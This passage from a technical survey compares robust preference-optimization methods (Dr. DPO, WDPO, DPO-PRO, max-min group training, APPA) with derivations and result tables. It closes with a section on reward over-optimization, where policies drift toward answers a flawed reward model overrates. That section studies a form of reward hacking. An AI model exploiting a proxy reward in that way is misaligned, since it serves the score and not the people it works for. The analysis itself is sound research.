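Dr. DPO's formula selects the reweighting under which the policy has the highest likelihood, and therefore the lowest loss. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimizing against the worst case, but it is the most favorable distribution in the set, so Dr. DPO is not DRO in the sense defined earlier. It makes sense as a way to discount suspicious labels, but there is no reason to expect it to protect a minority whose preferences the policy currently ranks wrongly.

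Wu and colleagues tested it with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues with human preference labels. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels at random. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips (%) | Accuracy, 40% flipped (%) | Win rate, no flips (%) | Win rate, 40% flipped (%) |
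|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO had a negative price on both measures when no flips were added. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels already contained errors. The win rates call for some caution, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, even though its accuracy fell. It's hard to see why corrupted labels would improve a model's answers, so some of that increase may be noise in the evaluation.

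In Jian and Yang's emotion test, by contrast, Dr. DPO lowered average quality on both models, by as much as 4.59 points on LLaMA-3.2-1B. Their training labels came directly from a reward function, and they removed pairs with similar rewards. Few labels were therefore wrong, and Dr. DPO mostly gave less weight to comparisons that the policy still had to learn. A hedge can thus raise or lower average quality, depending on whether the data has the fault it targets.

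### A Wasserstein set becomes a gradient penalty

Xu and colleagues' other method, WDPO, lets the adversary move the training examples themselves. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort depends on how far each example has to move. Computing the exact worst case is impractical for a language model, but for a small radius there is a good approximation:

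1. If the adversary moves example $z_i$ by a small step $\delta_i$, the loss on it changes by about $\nabla_z \ell_i \cdot \delta_i$, where $\nabla_z \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the example.
2. The root-mean-square length of the steps may not exceed the radius $\rho$.
3. The most damaging choice is to move each example along its own gradient, with longer steps where the gradient is larger. This raises the average loss by $\rho$ times the root-mean-square gradient.

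The hedged loss is therefore approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \rho\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2}$$

The second term penalizes a policy whose loss changes sharply when the text changes slightly. Text consists of discrete tokens, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They also drop the square root to make the penalty easier to compute across many processors. Without the square root, the penalty is an upper bound on the original only when the mean squared gradient is above 1, and it is weaker than the original when the mean squared gradient is below 1.

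In theory, the set includes changes to the preference labels, but the penalty that WDPO computes covers only changes to the embeddings, so it guards most directly against rewording. If WDPO also helps when users' preferences change, that may be because a smoother policy overfits less, rather than because the training penalty covered such changes. WDPO also requires a second gradient computation at each step, and Xu and colleagues did not run it on their largest model because they lacked the computing resources.

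### Flipped labels and the size of the margin

Plain DPO always rewards a larger margin, while a hedge against flipped labels sets a finite target, which comes from an exact solution.

Let $M$ be the margin on a comparison. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$ if the label is right and $\log(1+e^{M})$ if someone has flipped it, and the difference between the two is exactly $M$. An adversary who may flip the label with a probability of up to $\rho$ will use the full allowance when $M$ is positive, since flipping then raises the loss, and none of it when $M$ is negative. Jian and Yang thus obtain the worst-case loss in closed form:

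$$\bar{\ell}(M) = \log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho\,\max(M, 0)$$

For positive $M$, the derivative is $-1/(1+e^{M}) + \rho$. Setting it to zero gives the best margin, $M^\star = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With a flip budget of 10%, this is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

| Flip budget $\rho$ | Best margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 |

At a budget of one half or more, the label carries no usable information, so it is best to learn nothing from it. At smaller budgets, the policy can still change a great deal. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference in log probabilities, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. This is less extreme than it sounds because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

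This loss is identical to plain DPO's when the policy disagrees with a label and to conservative DPO's when it agrees. Conservative DPO is an older variant that treats each label as wrong with a fixed probability. A mislabeled comparison therefore has the same effect as under plain DPO until the policy agrees with the wrong label, and the hedge reduces that effect only afterward. This may help explain why conservative DPO did little against noise in the tests by Wu and colleagues. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 55.31%, compared with 55.23% for DPO. Its win rate was about 3 points lower than DPO's both with and without flips.

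The best method also depends on the kind of error. Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of training labels. When they chose the labels at random, rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of random flips, did best. When they flipped the comparisons with the largest reward gaps, as a saboteur might, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and the margin penalty did best at high ones.

### Confining the uncertainty to the label

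Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that hedging should cover only the preference labels. A developer chooses the prompts and generates the answers, so more data reduces the uncertainty about them, but people's judgments stay noisy however many the developer collects. If the adversary can change the distribution of prompts and answers as well as the labels, it can put weight on cases that hardly ever occur, and the policy then gives up quality on common cases to prepare for rare ones.

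The argument has limits. Users' prompts can change after release even if their preferences do not. And in KLDPO, the adversary cannot add prompts that are missing from the data, though it can give rare ones a lot of weight.

Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who would prefer the first answer. The adversary may replace it with any $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

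so the worst case is $q$ moved by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ against the policy's current ranking, with a limit at 0 or 1. The adversary has the most room when people are evenly split and none when they are unanimous. Training needs no approximation and almost no extra computation.

Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.1 and 70% of people prefer the first answer. DPO's target margin would be 0.85. In DPO-PRO, the adversary can lower the 70% to about 56%, which reduces the target margin to 0.22. If only 60% prefer the first answer, the adversary can push the share below one half, so the best margin is zero. At this radius, the policy learns nothing from comparisons where people split more evenly than about 65 to 35.

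Many datasets contain only one label per comparison, so the recorded $q$ is 0 or 1. DPO-PRO then reduces to plain DPO unless the developer softens the labels by hand. It also offers little protection when the estimate of $q$ is close to 0 or 1 but wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by mixing each training preference with its opposite. The table compares DPO-PRO with DPO by win rate against the dataset's preferred answers. A reward model and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, served as separate judges.

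| Radius $\rho$ | Price, reward model (points) | Price, GPT-4o-mini (points) | Gain at 30% flips, GPT-4o-mini (points) | Gain at 60% flips, GPT-4o-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | −2.76 | 0.53 | −1.02 | 1.78 |
| 0.03 | −1.51 | 2.06 | −2.86 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 3.44 | −2.65 | 1.00 |

For the two smaller radii, whether hedging helps or hurts depends on the judge. At 30% flips, the hedge did worse than DPO under both judges. It helped only at 60%, where most of the training preferences are reversed. In that condition, every training preference lies between 40% and 60%, so at a radius of 0.1 the hedged objective is already optimal at the starting policy, and the hedge protects the model only by keeping it from learning from the data.

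The second test used an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write rules for deciding which mothers in an Indian health program should receive phone calls. With clean preferences, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%, a much larger gap than in the first test. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Hedging doesn't explain why DPO-PRO's win rate rose by nearly 29 points when the data got worse, so neither its loss on clean data nor its gain on flipped data is reliable.

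### A slower guarantee

Hedging may also require more data. For WDPO and KLDPO, Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For plain DPO, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. To halve the error bound, a developer needs 4 times as much data with DPO and 16 times as much with WDPO or KLDPO.

The slower statistical rate for the hedged methods may come from the proof rather than from hedging. The proof first shows that the loss on the sample is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the loss on the whole population. Because the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best parameters, a gap of $n^{-1/2}$ in the loss limits the distance only to $n^{-1/4}$. The same argument would give the same slow rate for plain DPO. The faster result for DPO comes from working with the gradient of the loss, which has a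 simple formula there but not in the hedged problem. Xu and colleagues call a better rate for robust DPO an open question. Jian and Yang use a similar argument for TPO and also get a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is now the size of the smallest group in the data.

These theorems assume a simplified policy whose log probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, and data that cover those features well under every distribution in the uncertainty set. Their rates measure the distance to the best hedged policy, so they don't measure how much performance hedging sacrifices.

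### Were the unhedged baselines well tuned?

A hedge looks better when the unhedged policy is poorly trained. The emotion test by Xu and colleagues showed the expected trade-off, but their second experiment did not. They trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. The labels came from equal mixtures of two qualities. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores they checked, including some not used in training. This could mean that hedging reduced overfitting, or that DPO's settings were poor.

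The third experiment suggests that the settings were poor. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers that ArmoRM ranked highest and lowest out of ten, then tested it on six public benchmarks. Jian and Yang later trained the same model with plain DPO, also using ArmoRM labels but with different prompts and settings.

| Benchmark (%) | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
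|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 72–75 | 75.4 |
| MATH (hard mathematics) | 3 | 22–24 | 19.5 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 44 | 34–36 | 38.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29 | 29–31 | 30.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

KLDPO's large gain on IFEval and large loss on MuSR both shrink when it is compared with the second DPO run, which is within 5 points of KLDPO on every benchmark. Xu and colleagues' DPO run is the outlier, especially with its 3% on mathematics. They set $\beta$ to 0.01 for all their LLaMA models, while Jian and Yang used 0.1. A low $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the starting model and lose abilities. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their DPO model's IFEval score dropped from 62% to 53% between the second and fourth passes through the data. They compared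 KLDPO with the better of these two stopping points, but a higher $\beta$ might have closed most of the gap.

On a 3-billion-parameter model, KLDPO scored 74% on IFEval, above the 61.5% that Jian and Yang got with DPO. But when Jian and Yang ran WDPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged 28.0%, slightly below DPO's 28.3%.

Their own method, TPO, raises the same question. It combines the margin penalty for flipped labels with small adversarial changes to the prompt's embeddings and extra weight for the worst-served groups. They tested it on four models with the emotion data, and the gain was again for the worst-served group when the groups, prompts and preferences all shifted at once.

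| Model | DPO accuracy (%) | TPO accuracy (%) | Price (points) | Worst-case gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.87 | 86.95 | −0.08 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.60 | 79.69 | −1.09 | 1.27 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 88.75 | 90.57 | −1.82 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 85.24 | 90.55 | −5.31 | 3.89 |

The price is negative or close to zero in every case. But in both families, DPO did worse on the larger model than on the smaller one, by 8 points for Qwen, and the most negative price was on one of these larger models. The test pairs may have been harder for the larger models, or the training settings may have suited the smaller ones better.

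On the smallest model, each of TPO's three parts had a price of between 0.9 and 2.0 points when used alone, yet all three together had none. Hedging only against flipped labels had a price of 1.23 points and raised average accuracy under a shift in preferences by only 0.35. Jian and Yang repeated each of these runs with three random seeds, and results for the same method typically varied by a few tenths of a point. The individual prices are therefore probably real, but it is unclear why they don't add up.

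### How realistic are the tests?

All the preference shifts in these experiments are artificial. Xu and colleagues, like Jian and Yang, took labels from reward models and then changed the mixture of rewards. In Jian and Yang's experiments, the weight on anger rose from 20% to 80%, but DPO's accuracy fell by only 4 points on one model and 2 on the other. Most test pairs must therefore have kept a preferred answer that the policy already ranked first, so the shift was milder than one would expect from the change in weight.

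Random label flips are also easier to handle than real labeling errors, because real labelers can share a bias, such as the taste for long answers mentioned earlier. The margin penalty makes the policy less confident in such labels but doesn't change which answer it prefers. Dr. DPO could make the problem worse, because it would treat the few labels that contradict the bias as mistakes.

All four papers include a condition without added noise or shift, so a reader can usually work out how much performance a robust method loses there, although Xu and colleagues report this for the emotion test only as a curve. Four papers are too few to show how common such losses are. Wu and colleagues trained the largest model in the four papers, with 13 billion parameters, on the HH data, where Dr. DPO reached a win rate of 63.67%, compared with 59.05% for DPO. Because the HH labels come from real people,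 this result is better evidence than the emotion tests that discounting suspicious labels can improve performance enough to offset any loss. It is little evidence of how well the method works for users whose preferences differ from the labelers'.

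## Protecting the worst-served group of users

The hedges described so far change the weight, wording or labels of comparisons regardless of who made them. A developer who knows or can infer each labeler's group can instead train the model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group.

### Why one reward model follows the majority

Suppose 80% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B just as strongly. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of the time. A reward model fitted to these comparisons understates how much the majority likes A and gets the minority's preference backward.

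Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe this averaging in general terms. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older route with a separate reward model.) Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the comparisons and $p_u$ the probability that its members prefer one answer to another. With enough data, the reward model reproduces the weighted average:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

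They also prove a lower bound on what group $u$ loses compared with having a policy trained on its own reward:

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences. The constants $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ describe the reward model's features and the policy. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more unusual, but the constants are hard to measure, so the bound is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward training. But when two groups want opposite things, no shared policy can serve each group as well as its own policy would, and max-min training can only change how the shortfall is divided between them.

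To measure the effect, they had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences and fitted one reward model to the mixed comparisons.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for majority (%) | Accuracy for minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

Most of the minority's loss appears as soon as the ratio reaches 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model ranks more than half of the minority's pairs wrongly. Overall accuracy, weighted by each group's share of users, is 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1, so a developer who checked only that number would miss the problem.

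### Training for the worst-off cluster

MaxMin-RLHF does not need group labels, but it does need to know which user made each comparison:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each user to the one that gives the highest probability to that user's recorded choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own users, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Score the current policy with every reward model, and find the cluster with the lowest average score.
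4. Update the policy to raise that cluster's score, subject to the KL penalty, and return to step 3.

In tests with 60 training users from two equal groups, the clustering sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, although it started with the right number of clusters. Step 3 can more easily go wrong because it compares scores from different reward models, whose zero points are arbitrary. A cluster can therefore look worst off merely because its model gives lower scores.

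Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, with movie reviews. The majority, 80% of users, wanted positive reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and neither group cared much about what the other wanted. Single-reward training gave positive but long reviews, while max-min training gave positive, short ones. The test therefore shows that max-min training can correct neglect of a minority, but it provides little evidence about groups whose preferences conflict.

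They then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three datasets, each with two groups whose preferences differed. The table gives win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4. Group B is the minority whenever the ratio is uneven.

| Training | P1: A / B (%) | P2: A / B (%) | P3: A / B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.85 / 52.62 |
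| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 / 44.00 | 55.55 / 51.72 | 55.56 / 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 58.06 / 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

Compared with the single reward at a 6:1 ratio of majority to minority, max-min lowered the majority's win rate on P3 by 0.28 points and raised the minority's by 8.89. For a population with that ratio, the average win rate rises by about 1 point, so the price of robustness is negative.

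These numbers are imprecise because the evaluation used only 50 prompts. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two policies has a standard error of up to 10. A value like 58.06% cannot come from 50 plain wins and losses, so ties may have reduced the count further. The 0.28-point loss could therefore reflect no change, a real loss of several points, or a gain. The 8.89-point gain would not be convincing alone, but group B does better under max-min than under every single-reward policy in all three datasets. Max-min therefore probably does help group B, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

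The comparison at 6:1 also changes both the training method and the mix of users, because the max-min policy learned from an even mix. Compared with a single reward also trained on an even mix, max-min gained 1.93 points for group A on P3 and 2.94 for group B. Much of the minority's apparent gain may therefore come from balanced data.

### Raising the weight of groups with high loss

GR-DPO, the method from Ramesh and colleagues, needs a group label on every comparison but no reward model. It minimizes the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss:

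$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of $N_g$ comparisons from group $g$, out of $N$ in total. Each group has a weight $\alpha_g$, and the weights sum to one. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group in proportion to its size, then a comparison from that group.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that comparison, and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
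3. Rescale all the weights so that they again sum to one.
4. Update the policy on the comparison, with the update scaled by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for small groups appearing less often. On average, each step raises the logarithm of a group's weight by $\eta$ times its loss, before rescaling. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5, then after 1,000 steps with $\eta = 0.01$ the first group has 88% of the total weight. In practice, the extra weight lowers the first group's loss, and the weights tend to settle.

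Because the prompt names the user's group, a flexible enough policy can in theory serve every group as well as possible at once. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the max-min version of the KL-penalized reward objective therefore has the same best policy as the ordinary version. The group weights matter in practice because a real model learns all the groups' preferences with the same parameters and from limited data.

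Ramesh and colleagues' main experiment used Google's Gemma-2B and an international opinion survey. The training data came from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. The preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was a random other option. They replaced the DPO loss with the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. Averaged over five runs, the group-robust version of IPO had a lower loss for the worst-served country than plain IPO and ranked more of that country's pairs correctly. They plot these results but don't report an average across countries, so the experiment doesn't quantify the effect of robustness on average performance.

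The worst-served countries were the second and fifth, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list. Neither was the smallest, and Japan had the most data. The model was already weaker on both before preference training began. The experiment also repeats the averaging problem within each country, because it does not protect people who disagree with their country's most popular answer.

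In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size did nearly as well as the robust versions. The robust versions helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. But in two of the simulations, group-robust IPO lowered the worst group's training loss and still chose worse answers for the worst-served group than plain IPO did.

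### Mixing average and worst-group loss

Because pure max-min can be too conservative, as Ramesh and colleagues admit, they also propose a mixture, controlled by a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\chi(\pi) = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

The developer fixes the weights $\mu_g$, for instance at each group's expected share of users. At $\chi=0$ the objective is a weighted average, and at $\chi=1$ it is pure max-min. Group $g$'s total weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, so every group keeps at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ no matter how well the policy serves it.

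The parameter $\chi$ works much like a radius. In the example of answers A, B and C, the minority is 20% of users, and its weight can rise to $0.2 + 0.8\chi$. The robust policy switches from A to the bland answer C once $\chi$ exceeds 0.125, because the minority's weight can then exceed 30%, the earlier switching point. A developer who chooses $\chi = 0.5$ as a moderate setting would be preparing for a population in which the minority could make up 60% of users.

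Ramesh and colleagues tried six values of $\chi$ in a simulation. As $\chi$ rose, the worst group's loss fell and the average loss increased, as expected. They did not run this comparison on a language model, and they leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

### Objections to max-min and the egalitarian reply

A few unrepresentative labels from a very small group could redirect the whole model's training. For a group with 1% of the data, the factor $N/N_g$ is 100. With $\eta = 0.01$, a single comparison with a loss of 0.7 then roughly doubles the group's weight before rescaling. The same loss from a group with half the data raises its weight by only 1.4%.

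Noise is a more serious problem because it can make the worst-group loss impossible to reduce, however well the policy learns the other groups' preferences. If a group's labels are coin flips, no policy can bring its expected loss below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is also every group's loss at the start of training. The starting policy is therefore optimal under pure max-min. With any $\chi$ below 1, the objective again gives some reward for serving the other groups.

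In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) identify the underlying fault, which is that GR-DPO limits the largest loss and not the largest regret, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss it could reach. A group with a loss of 0.69 that cannot go lower has no regret, while a group at 0.50 that could reach 0.30 has a regret of 0.20. Minimizing the largest regret would direct training toward the second group. But the developer would first have to estimate the lowest loss each group could reach, which is hardest for small groups.

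Max-min also ignores how much everyone else loses. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two policies, where the robust one is better by $\Delta$ for a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of preferences and worse by $\Delta$ for the rest. Choosing the robust policy lowers the average by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, nine people each lose as much as one person gains. Max-min would make the same choice if each of the nine lost ten times as much, as long as they remained better off than the tenth person.

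Egalitarians accept this consequence. Citing the economist Amartya Sen, Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, that society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member. On this view, a gain to the majority doesn't make up for a loss to the minority, because the people who lose receive none of the gain. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) adds the objection that averaging gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the dataset. That share may depend on whom the developer happened to recruit.

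This reply addresses the complaint about small groups well, since a person's claim to a useful answer doesn't depend on how many others share their tastes, but it handles the complaint about noise poorly, because a high loss caused by unreliable labels isn't evidence that anyone is badly served. The egalitarian rule also concerns individuals, while these methods protect groups, so they don't help a badly served person in a well-served group.

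### Newer measurements of the price

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared training on the average group reward with training on the worst group's reward. The experiments used three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and two opinion surveys, one across countries and one across US demographic groups. Each model had to predict a typical group's views without knowing which group would score the prediction, so all groups shared one answer.

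Their own method, APPA, lies between the two. It keeps a running score for each group and gives more weight to groups with lower scores. A group whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. No group's weight falls to zero. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, training returns to a plain average.

The table shows results for ranking survey answers by popularity. Scores run from 0 to 100, and both price and gain are relative to training on the average.

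| Survey and model | Worst-group training: price | Worst-group training: gain | APPA: price | APPA: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma-2-2B | −0.6 | 6.1 | −4.2 | 10.2 |
| International, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.5 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| International, Qwen3-0.6B | −0.6 | 5.6 | −2.6 | 7.6 |
| US, Gemma-2-2B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| US, Llama-3.2-3B | 4.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1.5 |
| US, Qwen3-0.6B | −0.4 | 2.7 | −2.6 | 2.0 |

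Compared with standard training, worst-group training changed the average score by anything from a slight gain to a loss of 7.5 points. The largest loss came with one of the smaller gains for the worst group. In that case, both the average and the worst group's score ended below those of the model before reinforcement learning, so either worst-group training was a poor safeguard or the training failed. On a second task, predicting the share of people who chose each answer, worst-group training lowered the average score by at most half a point on the two larger models. But it changed the worst group's score by only −1.3 to 0.5 points, so that group benefited little, if at all.

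APPA scored higher on average than average training in five of the six rows. This deserves some suspicion, because training on the average should produce the best average. On the second task with the international survey, average training left Qwen3-0.6B slightly worse than it started. As with the hedged versions of DPO, part of the apparent benefit may come from a weak baseline. The tables also have no error bars, and the target opinions came from another model's predictions of the survey results.

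### Serving groups separately

Other recent work favors tailoring answers to each group or user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging rewards across different clusters of users can produce a reward that represents no one. One option is to build a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds one for a country's point of view, removing the comparisons on which a general reward model already matches that country's preferences.

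The training algorithm may also need to change. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each answer relative to other sampled answers, so the "group" in its name is a set of answers, not people. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that normalizing scores this way has a structural limitation when users' rewards differ, and proposes a personalized variant.

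Separate models become impractical when groups overlap, because a person can be young, a parent and an expert at once. The method from Brodkey and colleagues keeps one distribution over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' distributions. It needs only one comparison per person, and after each comparison it updates every group that includes the user.

Distortion is the value a group would get from its own best fixed mix of answers, divided by the value it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group loses nothing. In a test using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08 under the method, compared with 1.28 under a shared policy that no other mix could beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. The worst-served group therefore got roughly 93% of the value of its own best mix instead of 78%. Choosing a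 coffee at random gave 1.12, which was also better for the worst-served group than the shared policy. In a second test, a language model playing different people rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the distortion was 1.07 under the method and 1.36 under the shared policy. Both tests used only a few fixed options, so they don't show how well the method would work for fine-tuning a language model.

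The method also comes with a guarantee. If $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more, then with enough data every group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\kappa+1}{e^\kappa-1}$$

This is about 1.08 at $\kappa=1$ and 2.07 at $\kappa=4$. The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable because a person who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. Groups whose members share a favorite answer can get close to 1 at any $\kappa$.

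Serving groups separately has drawbacks. The system must know each user's groups, and the total number of comparisons it needs is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. Refusals can still fall unevenly on different groups. Knowing the group also helps only if it predicts what a person wants. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee. When all groups must share one policy, they point to Latham and Moharrami (2026), who maximize average value subject to a minimum for each protected group. Unlike max-min, this method doesn't sacrifice any more average value once every protected group has reached its minimum.

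## Hedging against errors in the reward model

Even with clean comparisons, the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem called reward over-optimization. A developer can hedge against it by changing how the policy uses the scores.

### How over-optimization develops

Asking people to judge every answer during training would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized policies against the small models and tracked both scores. The proxy reward, from the small model, kept rising, while the held-out reward, from the large one, rose at first and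 then fell.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The gain in held-out reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the reward model's size and data. The first formula describes reinforcement learning. The second describes best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. On these curves, the whole gain is gone when $d$ reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak for reinforcement learning, and twice that value for best-of-$n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

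Simple noise can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average. Choosing high-scoring answers improves true quality by only half as much as the scores suggest, but it still improves it on average. For true quality to fall, the reward model must make other kinds of errors, such as badly overrating unusual answers that training then makes common.

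DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits the results of DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the held-out reward.

More data postpones the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as picking the best of many random draws using a limited number of comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

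$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once the KL divergence $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises this limit by only about 2.3 units.

They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak held-out reward, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The data therefore support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. In these tests, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

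### Pessimism in one formula

Pessimism means lowering the reward for answers the reward model is uncertain about. Developers usually estimate this uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores differ. They can then train the language model on the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one problem. For a given answer, let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards. An adversary may replace it with another distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is what remains in the worst case:

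$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescale, which shifts weight toward low rewards. If $p$ is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the result simplifies to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

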